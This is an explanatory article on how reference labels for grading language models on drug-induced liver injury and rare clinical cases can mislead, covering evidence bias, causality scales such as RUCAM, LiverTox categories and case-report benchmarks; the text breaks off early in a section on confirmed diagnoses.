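# Independent Reference Labels for Grading Language Model Answers Where Evidence Is Sparse and Errors Are Costly

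## What a reference label is and why sparse evidence makes it unreliable

A reference label is the answer that an evaluator treats as correct when grading a language model. The evaluator compares each of the model's answers with its label and reports how often they match. Anyone can check a label for a school arithmetic problem by redoing the sum, but parts of medicine offer no such check. When the question is whether a drug causes a rare reaction, whether two drugs are dangerous together, or which unusual disease a patient has, the label may rest on a few published cases, an incomplete literature or the opinions of specialists who disagree. If the label is wrong, the evaluator can mark a good answer down or a bad one up, and nobody can tell from the final score that this has happened.

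Liver injury from medicines is a convenient example because several groups have already tested language models on it. Doctors have no objective test for it and diagnose it by ruling out other causes. Much of it is also unpredictable, and this form typically affects at most 1 patient in 10,000, according to Walker, Ryder and colleagues (2020) in *The evolution of strategies to minimise the risk*.

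### One question, four possible labels

Suppose an evaluator asks a model, "Can this drug injure the liver?", and the model answers no. The evaluator cannot yet mark the answer right or wrong because the question is ambiguous. "Can" might mean that one injured patient anywhere is enough for a yes, or that injury is common enough to change what doctors prescribe. The answer can also depend on the dose. Aspirin, for example, is toxic to the liver in overdose but not at ordinary doses.

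The evaluator also needs a rule for converting graded evidence into yes or no. LiverTox, a US National Institutes of Health website, reviews the liver effects of more than 1,300 medicines. The scale in its *Categorization Of The Likelihood Of Drug Induced Liver Injury* (2019) runs from A (a well-known cause of liver injury) through D (a possible cause) to E (an unlikely cause), with E* for drugs that are suspected but lack a convincing case. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) classified the newer drugs in their test by counting A and B as positive, D and E as negative and everything else as unresolved. *Machine Learning to Predict Drug-Induced Liver Injury* counts C as positive and E* as negative. A model that answers yes about a category C drug would be marked correct under the second rule but left ungraded under the first.

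Behind these choices lies a larger one, about what the label is a label of. It can mean any of four things:

- what is true, that is, whether the drug injures livers, whatever anyone has noticed so far
- what present evidence supports, given the studies and reports available on a stated date
- what competent experts would accept as a reasonable answer
- what stands in a named source, such as the drug's entry in LiverTox

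The four usually agree for a drug that has been in use for sixty years. But a drug approved last spring can be harmful when there is no evidence of harm yet, experts are unwilling to commit themselves, and the database has no entry for it.

Reference labels and expert judgment can differ for older drugs too. Shi and colleagues asked five models about the liver risk of 47 drugs. One of these, the blood pressure drug aliskiren, had a positive label taken from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists. One model, answering from memory, rated it low risk. That answer is wrong according to the FDA lists, but two expert reviewers accepted the low-risk category. The stricter reviewer objected only to the wording, which paired a risk score of zero with high confidence. Across 24 low-risk answers, one reviewer found every category reasonable and the other found 22 reasonable. The remaining two concerned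 bupivacaine, a local anaesthetic, which the stricter reviewer wanted rated moderate because of rare published cases. These reviews show that experts would sometimes overrule the list. They can't show how often, because there were only two reviewers and the sample was hand-picked.

Primaquine, an antimalarial, is an example of the opposite conflict. The same study used it as a control that was not expected to injure the liver, until a second search of article titles and abstracts found direct evidence that it had. Under the original label, a model that said primaquine injures the liver would have been marked wrong even though the evidence supported its answer.

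Anyone can check a label based on a named source, but the label can still be wrong. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2026), three liver specialists graded 150 answers, and any statement absent from the LiverTox website counted as a hallucination, meaning something the model had made up. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered without access to LiverTox that long use of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin may lead to cirrhosis, which the study lists as a fabricated association. Yet LiverTox's entry on nitrofurantoin names cirrhosis in its first paragraph, and its bibliography includes a 1975 report of four women with liver damage from the drug, three of whom had cirrhosis. The answer was therefore right by the graders' own standard. The entry's section on outcomes mentions only that chronic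 injury persists in rare instances, so someone who checked that section alone could easily have missed the references to cirrhosis.

The evaluator must also name the source of the label. Walker and colleagues compared the liver injury labels that different research groups had given to the same drugs. Of 422 drugs in an FDA reference database, only 189 had consistent labels across the publications. Pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, was labeled positive in three publications and negative in four others.

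No evaluator can look up the truth, so every usable label is a stand-in for it. A label that records what a named source says is suitable for testing whether a system can find and repeat an entry. Anyone who reports that score as accuracy about liver injury is claiming more than the test measured.

### Sparse evidence and skewed evidence

Evidence is sparse when there are few observations. If a drug injures 1 in 10,000 patients, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 patients in a study will be injured. An evaluator who then labels the drug harmless has made an ordinary small-sample error. More patients would make this error less likely, since the chance of seeing no injuries falls to 5% with 30,000 patients.

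Skewed evidence is a separate problem, in which what an observation shows affects whether it gets published. A doctor writes up a case because it is severe, surprising, or unusually clear, while routine cases stay in the hospital's files. If *N* people take a drug, a fraction *r* of them suffer injury, and a fraction *p* of those injuries get published, the literature will hold about *N* × *r* × *p* cases. The evaluator wants to know *r*, but counting more published cases only gives a steadier estimate of the product, without correcting for *p*.

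Suppose two drugs each have a million users and each injure 100 of them. If doctors publish one in five injuries from the first drug and one in fifty from the second, the literature will contain 20 cases for the first and 2 for the second. Doubling the number of users would double the published cases to 40 and 4, but the first drug would still look ten times as dangerous, even though both injure users at the same rate.

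Real data show something similar. In *Severe Acute Liver Injury After Hepatotoxic Medication Initiation in Real-World Data*, Torgersen, Mezochow and colleagues (2024) used the records of 7.9 million US veterans to measure how often patients were hospitalized with severe liver injury after starting any of 194 drugs with at least four published liver cases. Of the 17 drugs with the highest rates, 11 were outside the top category for published cases, while 8 of the 42 drugs with the lowest rates were in it. The antibiotic metronidazole, with between 4 and 11 published cases, had a rate of 11.8 hospital admissions per 10,000 person-years (one person-year is one patient followed for one year). Amoxicillin with clavulanate, with 50 or more published cases, had a rate of 5.4.

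The hospital figures are also unreliable. Metronidazole's rate rests on 19 admissions, and when two liver specialists reviewed a random 75 admissions from the study, they attributed only 57 to a medicine. Hospital records can also be skewed. Lo Re, Newcomb and colleagues (2025), in *High‐Throughput Screening Using the Self‐Controlled Tree‐Based Scan Statistic*, scanned the prescriptions of 12,860 veterans admitted with severe liver injury and no earlier liver disease. The strongest signal was for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug. Nausea is also a symptom of liver injury, so some patients may have taken the drug because their livers were already failing. Lo Re and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the scan without such drugs. More records of the same kind would only have strengthened the false signal. An evaluator can reduce skew by using evidence that was collected in a different way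 and for different reasons.

### Independent of what?

That is why evaluators want independent labels. A label can be independent of one thing and not of another, so evaluators need to specify what it is independent of. The label is independent in the sense that matters if it and the other thing would not be wrong in the same way.

If a label comes from a website in the model's training data, a correct answer may be mere recall, and an answer that repeats an error from the website will be marked correct. In *Systematic analysis of hepatotoxicity*, two Llama models from Meta sorted drugs into classes much like those of the LiverTox website. Meta had not published its training sources, but they probably included the openly available literature, so nobody can say how much the models worked out and how much they remembered. Rao and colleagues gave four of their six systems passages from LiverTox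 before grading them against it, which is a fair test of lookup but cannot detect a mistake in LiverTox. Shi and colleagues kept all such reference lists out of their prompts, but two answers given from memory still cited one.

The label should also be independent of the grader, the person or program that compares the answer with the label. In the study by Rao and colleagues, the specialists were instructed to use the LiverTox website as their standard, so they had no formal way to fill its gaps from their own knowledge. Shi and colleagues handled this better. They gave two reviewers a packet that did not identify the model or reveal the label, and told them not to search the web, which left the reviewers free to contradict the label.

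Finally, a label should be independent of any other source the evaluator uses to confirm it. Walker and colleagues describe how the compilers of DILIrank, one of the FDA's lists, checked its classifications against LiverTox and other resources. When DILIrank and LiverTox agree about a drug, the evaluator may have counted the same case reports twice.

### Counting the errors

The evaluator can use the labels to sort a model's answers into four groups. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the counts below for a heart screening test on 1,000 people. The arithmetic is the same for a model that answers yes or no about 1,000 drugs.

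| | Label: injures the liver | Label: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| Model answers no | 40 | 700 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful drugs that the model classifies as harmful, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless drugs that it classifies as harmless, here 700 of 800, or 87.5%. Prevalence is the share of all drugs in the set that are harmful, here 20%. Each drug counts as harmful or harmless according to its reference label, so errors in the labels change all three figures.

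How much to trust a yes answer depends on the prevalence of harmful drugs. In the table, 160 of the 260 yes answers are right, or about 62%. If only 20 of the 1,000 drugs were harmful and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 16 of its 138 yes answers would be right, or about 12%.

Kappa measures agreement between two raters after removing the agreement expected by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

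κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

We can treat the model and the label as two raters. They agree on 860 drugs, so *p*ₒ is 0.86. The model answers yes 26% of the time and the label is positive 20% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.26 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.644. Kappa is therefore 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if nearly all the cases fall in one category, as they usually do with rare harms. At a prevalence of 2%, the same model would agree with the labels slightly more often, 87% of the time, but its kappa would drop to 0.17. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the reviewers agreed on 22 of 24 low-risk answers, or 91.7%. But one of them had accepted all 24, so the agreement expected by chance was also 91.7% and kappa was zero. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without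 the counts behind it.

None of these measures reflects how much harm an error does. The 40 harmful drugs that the model clears are false reassurances, and the 100 harmless drugs that it flags are false alarms. LiverTox's nitrofurantoin entry describes a 76-year-old woman who stopped the drug before she became jaundiced and recovered within six weeks, and a 46-year-old woman who took it for three and a half years and died of liver failure. False reassurance makes the second outcome more likely. A false alarm deprives a patient of a useful medicine, or leads to needless tests and worry.

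Suppose one false reassurance does as much harm as ten false alarms. The model in the table scores 40 × 10 + 100 = 500 units of harm. A model with 20 false reassurances and 250 false alarms scores 450, so it is better even though its accuracy is 73%, compared with 86% for the first model. The ratio of ten is arbitrary and ought to vary by drug. A false alarm does little harm if there is a good substitute, but it may do more harm than the liver injury would if the drug is the only treatment for a fatal disease. Shi and colleagues scored part of their data under three different sets of weights for this reason.

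### What to ask about a study's labels

*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) presents AQAT:RoB, a structured tool for assessing the risk of bias in studies where people judge a language model's answers to medical questions. The reader rates the risk from each of nine possible sources of bias as low, high or unclear. In a pilot, pairs of physicians without special training applied the tool to 16 studies and agreed on 86.1% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.70, which is respectable for a first trial. Agreement was lower on the risk of bias from how a study had chosen which model answers to assess, with a kappa of 0.30.

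Two of the nine points concern reference answers. The first covers who wrote them or where they came from, and whether they reflect a true reference standard. Ye and colleagues accept that medicine does not always have a single right answer, so they want researchers to choose the standard in advance, such as a guideline or expert consensus, and to justify it. Under the second, researchers who used only some of a question's acceptable reference answers should explain how they picked them, since always choosing the longest or most cautious will favour models that write that way. The tool covers blinding under a separate heading. Graders should not know whether an answer came from a model or from the reference set, and researchers should test whether the blinding worked, because a model's style can reveal which answers it wrote.

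The study by Rao and colleagues does fairly well on these points. It used a named source, chosen beforehand, and its graders did not know which model's answers they were reading. The tool's questions are not enough where evidence is sparse, because they do not cover whether the model had access to the reference answers, as four of the six systems did here. The test also left out the hard cases, because Rao and colleagues deliberately chose drugs with long, well-documented entries. The four systems with access to LiverTox produced no hallucinations by the study's count, but that result does not show how they would answer about a drug with two published cases.

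## Labels made by counting reported cases of harm

The simplest way to label a drug is to count the patients it has reportedly injured. A drug with many reported cases is labeled a known cause of harm, and one with few is labeled suspected or not suspected. This count misses some true cases and includes some false ones because it depends on a series of decisions. A doctor notices an injury, suspects a drug and writes a report. An assessor then judges whether the drug caused the injury, and a compiler adds up the accepted cases and compares the total with a threshold.

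### From an injured patient to a report

Mild liver injury often causes no symptoms, so a doctor who does not order a blood test will miss it. Torgersen and colleagues warn that doctors may run more liver tests on patients taking drugs with many reported cases, which would turn up still more cases for the same drugs.

A doctor who notices an injury can send a spontaneous report to a regulator or write the case up for a journal, but most do neither. Hazell and Shakir gathered 43 estimates of under-reporting from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. At these median rates, 1,000 patients with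 reactions would generate 60 reports in general, or 150 if they had the serious reactions covered by those studies.

Underreporting can distort the ranking of drugs if the missing share differs between them. Reporting rates vary widely, even for reactions that are hard to overlook. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives two figures for severe skin reactions. Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of 4% (about 27) of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets. At one Australian centre, 71.6% (58) of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report.

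Some of the variation has little to do with the drugs. In *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, Hailu and Mohammed (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction. In Ghana, reports rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Medicines there are very unlikely to have become ten times as harmful in six years, so most of the increase must come from better reporting.

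Publicity can also raise the count. After a regulator's warning or a news story, doctors may recognize a harm they used to miss and report old cases along with new ones, which is called stimulated reporting. Reports to the FDA of serious drug reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Wider use of medicines therefore explains only part of the rise, but the figures do not separate publicity from other causes, such as riskier drugs or easier reporting. Still, even a modest effect could change a label. If a drug injures 600 people and doctors report 6% of them, there will be 36 reports. If a warning doubles the reporting rate, there will be 72, and the drug will cross a threshold of 50 without becoming more dangerous.

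Many patients take several drugs, so the reporter must also decide which one to blame. The FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), its database of spontaneous reports, allows only one primary suspect per report. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that listed pegfilgrastim as the primary suspect for febrile neutropenia, a dangerous combination of fever and low white blood cell count. The patients were having chemotherapy, which often causes the condition, and their doctors had prescribed pegfilgrastim to prevent it. Counting primary suspects adds each of these reports to pegfilgrastim's total.

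### Deciding whether the drug was the cause

Causality assessment is meant to catch such mistakes. The most general method, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, has six categories.

| WHO-UMC category | What the assessor should find |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other drug can explain the event; plausible response to stopping the drug; a specific, recognized kind of reaction; the event returns on re-exposure, if that evidence is needed |
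| Probable | Reasonable timing; another cause is unlikely; reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event; information on stopping may be missing |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable; other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data and is seeking or examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

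Since most reports belong in the middle categories, WHO-UMC advises assessors to try "possible" or "probable" first and move up or down until the criteria fit. The rating depends heavily on small differences in wording. "Reasonable" timing is any timing that is not unreasonable, while "plausible" timing requires a positive argument that the drug was responsible. WHO-UMC acknowledges that no such system can measure likelihood precisely and reliably or turn uncertainty into certainty.

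The Naranjo scale uses points instead of an overall impression. The assessor answers ten questions on matters such as timing, recovery, re-exposure, other possible causes and earlier reports of the same reaction. The scale rates the drug as a definite cause at 9 points or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause at 0 or less. It applies to any drug reaction, so it has no questions specific to the liver.

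Liver injury has a dedicated scale, RUCAM, and LiverTox's *Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM) in Drug Induced Liver Injury* (2019) explains how to score it. The assessor starts with the blood levels of ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, and alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that rises when bile cannot drain. The assessor divides each level by the upper limit of its normal range, then divides the ALT result by the alkaline phosphatase result to get a ratio, *R*, which shows the type of injury. An *R* above 5 means the damage is mainly to liver cells.

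In an invented example, a 60-year-old woman falls ill 20 days after starting a drug for the first time. Her ALT is 400, which is 10 times the upper limit of 40, and her alkaline phosphatase is 138, which is 1.2 times the limit of 115. *R* is 10 / 1.2, or about 8.3. She stops the drug, and her ALT falls to 300 by day 8 and to 150, or 3.75 times the limit, by day 21. RUCAM measures the fall as a share of the excess over the normal limit, so by day 21 it is (10 − 3.75) / (10 − 1), or 69%.

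| RUCAM item | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time to onset | Day 20, still taking the drug | +2 |
| Course after stopping | ALT excess halved within 30 days but not within 8 | +2 |
| Age | 55 or over | +1 |
| Alcohol | None | 0 |
| Other drugs | Started an antibiotic known to injure the liver in the same week | −2 |
| Other causes | Doctors ruled out viral hepatitis A, B and C, blocked bile ducts, alcohol and poor blood supply, but not complications of her other illnesses | +1 |
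| Re-exposure | None | 0 |
| Subtotal | | 4 |

The last item, the drug's record of liver injury, adds 0, 1 or 2 points. A total score of 3 to 5 means "possible", 6 to 8 "probable" and 9 or more "highly probable". The woman's case scores 4 (possible) if the drug is new and has no record, but 6 (probable) if its liver risk is already well established. A compiler who accepts only probable cases would count her case against the old drug but not the new one.

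Other parts of the score are also fragile. If the woman had been 50, the new drug would have scored 3 in her case. LiverTox classes a score of 3 as "possible" in its RUCAM manual but as "unlikely" in its overview of causality methods. Drugs that are well documented as causes of liver injury can also fall short of the top grade. Typical liver injury from amoxicillin with clavulanate often scores at most 7, because it tends to appear after the patient has finished the course, which lowers the score by a point.

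Hayashi, Lucena and colleagues (2022), in *A revised electronic version of RUCAM for the diagnosis of DILI* (drug-induced liver injury), used two large patient registries to try to improve the scale. They dropped age, alcohol and pregnancy because none of them significantly helped to identify probable cases. In 194 test cases, their revision, RECAM, agreed with expert opinion slightly better than RUCAM did. Its weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.62 against RUCAM's 0.56, a difference that could easily be chance. RECAM was clearly better at identifying the cases that experts rated most likely to be DILI.

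RECAM also scores a drug's record by its LiverTox category. The assessor adds 3 points for category A or B, 1 point for C, D or E*, and none for E. LiverTox bases these categories on counts of published cases, so a new case scores higher when the drug already has many. If compilers use those scores to decide which cases to count, the gap between that drug and drugs with fewer cases will grow. This scoring makes sense for a doctor treating one patient, since a drug's record is evidence about what probably happened. But it also makes the acceptance of new cases depend on earlier ones, so an evaluator can't treat 50 accepted cases as 50 independent observations.

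### Experts and language models on the same reports

Three experienced assessors can reach similar verdicts, but they may need practice. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 55 cases from FAERS reports released in 2024. Three experts working separately assigned every drug in each case to a WHO-UMC category, making 337 judgments apiece. In a first trial on other cases, their agreement fell short of the target. After discussing how to read the criteria, they passed a second trial and then reached a Fleiss kappa (kappa for three or more raters) of 0.762 on the main set. The reference label was the majority verdict, and a fourth expert decided where all three differed.

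These reports were unusually complete. The study required exact start and end dates for every drug, and Jung and colleagues found only 5,346 eligible reports under nearly identical rules, although FAERS received about 1.48 million in 2024. Evidence strong enough for a "certain" label is also rare. Only 0.4% of that year's cases recorded a reaction that returned when the patient took the drug again. None of the first 50 sampled cases contained a "certain" pair, so Ha and colleagues had to add five cases to get any. In the final set, the experts rated 205 drugs unlikely, 87 probable, 39 possible and 5 certain, and could not assess one.

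Four models then judged the same material: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google. Newer models have since replaced all four. The best combination of model and prompt was 80.4% accurate, while a program that always answered "unlikely" would have scored about 61%. Kappa between the models and the expert label ranged from 0.368 to 0.641.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was weakest in the middle of the scale. It judged the 39 drugs that experts had rated "possible" five times each, and matched the experts in only 54 of 195 judgments. It moved 79 down to "unlikely" and 62 up to "probable". Errors in both directions may partly cancel out in a total across many drugs, but a drug with three cases could gain or lose its label because of a single error. The model gave much the same answers on each run, with a kappa of 0.915 between runs, but this doesn't show that the answers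 were accurate, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Jung and colleagues asked the narrower question of which drug was the main suspect. They used 50 cases and, as before, three experts. The experts named more than one suspect in 28 cases and none in five, because every drug's recorded start date in those five fell after the reaction. In the 45 cases with at least one suspect, the reporter's primary suspect was among the experts' choices 77.8% of the time. Pharmacy students matched the experts in 87.2% of cases, and models matched them in 86.7% to 92.0%, depending on the model and prompt.

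This is a good reason not to use the primary suspect field as a reference label. It is weaker evidence that models outperform reporters, because the experts and models worked from the same coded record, while the reporter may have known things about the patient that never reached the database. The models' confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they count five runs on each of 45 cases as 225 separate cases. The two studies don't independently confirm each other either. They come from the same research group, and the number of drugs and the patients' ages and sexes suggest that Jung's 50 cases are all among Ha's 55.

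### From a count to a category

LiverTox's categories come from *Categorization of drugs implicated in causing liver injury* (Björnsson and Hoofnagle, 2016), which counted convincing published cases for 671 drugs.

| Category | Published cases | Drugs | Share with a fatal case | Share with a positive re-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 or more | 48 | 98% | 89% |
| B | 12 to 49 | 76 | 54% | 41% |
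| C | 4 to 11 | 96 | 23% | 26% |
| D | 1 to 3 | 126 | 7% | 11% |
| E | None | 318 | | |

Another seven drugs injure the liver directly but only at high doses, and went into a category of their own.

The reasoning behind the categories is sensible, since a single report may be a misdiagnosis but fifty similar ones are unlikely to all be wrong. Assessors also need to know whether a drug has caused injury before, and Björnsson and Hoofnagle wanted a standard way to give them that information. Drugs in the table's higher categories are more likely to have killed someone, but that would happen even if every drug's cases were equally severe. If each published case had a 5% chance of being fatal, at least one death would appear for 92% of drugs with 50 cases, 64% of those with 20, 30% of those with 7 and 10% of those with 2. These figures are close to the real ones, so the pattern is weak evidence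 of how dangerous each drug is.

The cut-offs are arbitrary, as Björnsson (2016) acknowledges in *Hepatotoxicity by Drugs*. A twelfth case moves a drug from category C to B, though it adds hardly more evidence than the eleventh. Counts also take time to build up. All but one of the category A drugs had been on the market since 1999, and the plan was to update LiverTox entries only every three to four years. LiverTox has a separate category, X, for drugs too new or too rarely used to judge, and Björnsson and Hoofnagle left out drugs approved within the previous five years. Even so, a low count in categories C and D may reflect few users rather than a low risk.

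Teschke and Danan (2021), the scheme's harshest critics, argue in *The LiverTox Paradox* that LiverTox promised to assess its cases with RUCAM but instead judged causality by the number of publications. They checked the entries for 23 drugs and found no case details for 13 and incomplete details for the other 10. Four of the 13 were still in the highest category. A second list of 23 drugs gave similar results. Danan has a stake in the argument because he helped create RUCAM, but anyone can check the entries for case details.

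Björnsson and Hoofnagle's original paper partly answers this complaint. They rescored every case in categories C and D with RUCAM. One bad case matters most in those categories, because a drug with a single published case loses its label if that case fails. According to Björnsson, they also counted case series only if someone had formally assessed causality. Teschke and Danan are therefore wrong to suggest that the categories rest on case counts alone. They also wrongly describe the 47% of drugs without convincing cases as though experts had blamed them without evidence, when those drugs are in category E. Their complaint still holds for categories A and B, where the abstract mentions no such rescoring. Whatever method the compilers used, readers cannot check a case without seeing its details. Using RUCAM everywhere would not settle the matter, since Hayashi and colleagues, who include both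 Björnsson and Hoofnagle, list subjectivity and poor reliability among its faults.

### Counting the users as well as the cases

Even with better causality assessment, a count of cases doesn't account for how many people took the drug. A rate does, because it divides the number of cases by the number of people who took the drug. The study of US veterans by Torgersen and colleagues is the largest attempt to calculate such rates for drugs already suspected of injuring the liver.

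They began with 220 drugs and could study 194 of them, in patients who started one between 2000 and 2021. They left out patients with known liver or bile duct disease or suspicious blood tests in the previous year. They followed each patient for up to 12 months, stopping earlier if the patient came off the drug or developed another condition that could explain a liver injury. They counted hospital admissions in which blood tests showed severe liver injury within the first two days. There were 1,739 such admissions, and 473 of the patients died within 180 days.

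Rates ranged from 0 per 10,000 person-years for drugs such as the antibiotic minocycline to 86.4 for the HIV drug stavudine. The 17 drugs with the highest rates all had rates of 5 or more, and 11 of them were outside category A. Some statins were in category A or B but had rates below 1. Millions of people take these cholesterol drugs, so even a very low risk produces many cases to publish.

The counts were still somewhat informative. Of the 103 drugs with usable rates, 22 were in category A, and 6 of those (27%) were among the 17 with the highest rates. Of the other 81 drugs, 11 (14%) were among those 17. Drugs in category A were about twice as likely as the others to have a high rate. That difference is useful for deciding what to investigate but too weak for grading answers about individual drugs.

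Many drugs have no usable rate that an evaluator could substitute for the case count. Torgersen and colleagues left 91 of the 194 drugs out of their main analysis because the estimates were too imprecise, and 68 of those had no admissions. They did not study drugs with one to three published cases, where an evaluator most needs help.

The patients were also unrepresentative. They were 92.5% male, with an average age of 64, and more than half were taking five or more medicines. For oestrogen and progestin, the rate was 10.4 in men and 0 in women. Men and women usually take these hormones for different reasons, so the rate in men is a poor guide to the risk for most users.

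Illness can also make a drug seem more harmful than it is. Prochlorperazine, which doctors prescribe for nausea, had one of the highest rates, at 11.6, possibly because of the same problem that Lo Re and colleagues faced with ondansetron. Other drugs that a patient takes can have the same effect. When Torgersen and colleagues removed patients who had recently received another of the 17 high-rate drugs, the rate for the antifungal fluconazole fell from 6.0 to 1.8, and the rate for the blood pressure drug captopril fell from 5.8 to 2.6. If the evaluator labels every drug with a rate of 5 or more as high risk, removing these patients means that neither drug gets the label.

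An injury that occurs after a patient takes a drug may have another cause. Specialists linked 57 of 75 sampled admissions to a medicine, but they were judging whether any medicine had contributed, not whether the drug under study had. A patient who started several of the drugs could also appear in several groups.

Lo Re and colleagues later used the same health system's records to compare patients with themselves, checking whether injuries clustered in the first 133 days after a new prescription. This removes the effect of fixed differences between patients, such as sex. Among people without liver disease, injuries clustered after amoxicillin with clavulanate but not after metronidazole, although metronidazole's rate in the earlier study was about twice as high. For these two drugs, the self-comparison agrees better with the published case counts than with the rates.

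How drugs compare also depends on whether admissions are counted per person-year or per person starting the drug. Metronidazole had a slightly higher rate per person-year than isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug in category A (11.8 against 10.5). But patients take metronidazole briefly. The 423,666 people who started it contributed about 11 days each on average, and 19 of them were admitted, or 0.4 per 10,000 starters. Isoniazid's 20,476 starters contributed about 136 days each, and 11 were admitted, or 5.4 per 10,000. A patient deciding whether to begin a course would want the rate per starter, which is about twelve times as high for isoniazid.

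### Two drugs with three cases each

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether stavudine or the antifungal ketoconazole carries the higher risk of severe liver injury, and the model answers stavudine. Torgersen and colleagues recorded the same number of admissions for both drugs.

| | Stavudine | Ketoconazole |
|---|---|---|
| People who started the drug | 750 | 29,976 |
| Person-years of follow-up | 306 | 2,980 |
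| Admissions with severe liver injury | 3 | 3 |
| Adjusted rate per 10,000 person-years | 86.4 | 6.1 |
| LiverTox category, from published cases | B | A |

The answer's score depends on which label the evaluator chooses. An evaluator who labels by the number of admissions has to call the drugs equal and mark the answer wrong. One who labels by rate marks it right, because stavudine's rate is about 14 times ketoconazole's. The gap is wider per person starting the drug, at 40 admissions per 10,000 for stavudine and 1 per 10,000 for ketoconazole. An evaluator who uses published cases marks the answer wrong, because ketoconazole is in the higher category.

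The rate is the best of the three labels for this question, but it rests on only six admissions. If the two drugs had the same rate, at least three of the six would fall in stavudine's much smaller group about 1.3% of the time, before any adjustment for age and sex. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap. However, doctors prescribe stavudine alongside other HIV drugs, some of which also injure the liver, so stavudine may not have caused all the admissions in its group. The data support the statement that people starting stavudine were admitted with liver injury more often, but give weaker support to the statement that stavudine caused the injuries. An evaluator using the rate as a label should ask the model how often people were admitted, rather than whether stavudine was the cause.

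## Labels taken from single published case reports

Counting cases requires many reports of the same problem, but some patients are so unusual that only one report exists. Several research groups have built question sets in which each question and its answer come from a single report. The label is either the disease the doctors diagnosed or the step they took next.

### From one patient to one question

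Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, made OGCaReBench, a benchmark about patients whom standard guidelines do not cover. They started with 53,617 open-access reports from journals that regularly publish cases. They removed reports that were published before 2023, had more than three citations, or had more than one citation from anything other than another case report. They then drew 1,500 at random from the remaining 28,219.

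OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then extracted from each report a timeline of the patient's care, any obstacles to standard treatment, and the novelty that made the case worth publishing. Lee and colleagues dropped reports that only described a standard procedure in a rare disease. For the rest, GPT-5.2 wrote the patient's history up to the novel step, followed by a question about what to do next. The answer was the step the doctors took, in words copied from the timeline.

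One report describes a woman in her seventies with liver disease and bleeding from swollen veins around the rectum. The veins were too large for treatment through an endoscope, and a blood clot and fluid in her abdomen ruled out two other procedures. Her doctors passed a needle through the greater sciatic foramen, an opening in the pelvis, to reach the vein and block it. The question based on this report lists the obstacles and asks which emergency procedure "would provide optimal hemorrhage control". The label is the needle procedure, but the report shows that the doctors chose it, not that it was the best option.

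Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 then disguised the questions. It could change a patient's age or ethnicity, replace medical terms with synonyms, adjust test results and add irrelevant illnesses, but it had to keep the answer the same. Finally, physicians in internal medicine or paediatrics rated each question and answer from 1 to 5, and Lee and colleagues kept the 639 pairs that scored 4 or 5. They report eight raters in the main text but three beside the rating instructions.

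This is more checking than most benchmarks get, but the raters saw the answer along with the question. A high rating means a physician found the answer plausible after reading it, which is easier to achieve than a physician giving the same answer unprompted. The set also includes 169 surgery questions and 32 orthopaedics questions, both outside the raters' stated specialties.

GPT-5.2 also graded each model's answer as either equivalent to the label or a mismatch. Without help, GPT-5.2 matched 56.0% of the labels, the best result among nine models. The best specialist medical model matched 42.1%. GPT-5.2 matched 82.2% when a search program gave it five case reports for each question.

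The search program used by Lee and colleagues searched all 53,617 reports, including the one behind each question, and put that source report in its top five for 82.9% of questions. When GPT-5.2 was given the source report directly, it matched 89.8% of labels. If it had matched 89.8% whenever the search found the source and 56.0% otherwise, its overall score would have been about 84%, close to the actual score. The same calculation for a single retrieved report gives 78%, and the actual score was 76.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models need access to published cases, but finding the source report could explain the whole gain. There is no sign that reports about other patients helped, and those are the only reports a doctor has for a new patient.

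### A confirmed diagnosis and a treatment that seemed to work

Doctors can often confirm a suspected diagnosis with evidence they collect later. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built the SDBench benchmark from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. A blood test for toxic alcohols could confirm the poisoning, whatever the doctors had first believed. A model that blamed an antibiotic was wrong about what had happened to the patient.

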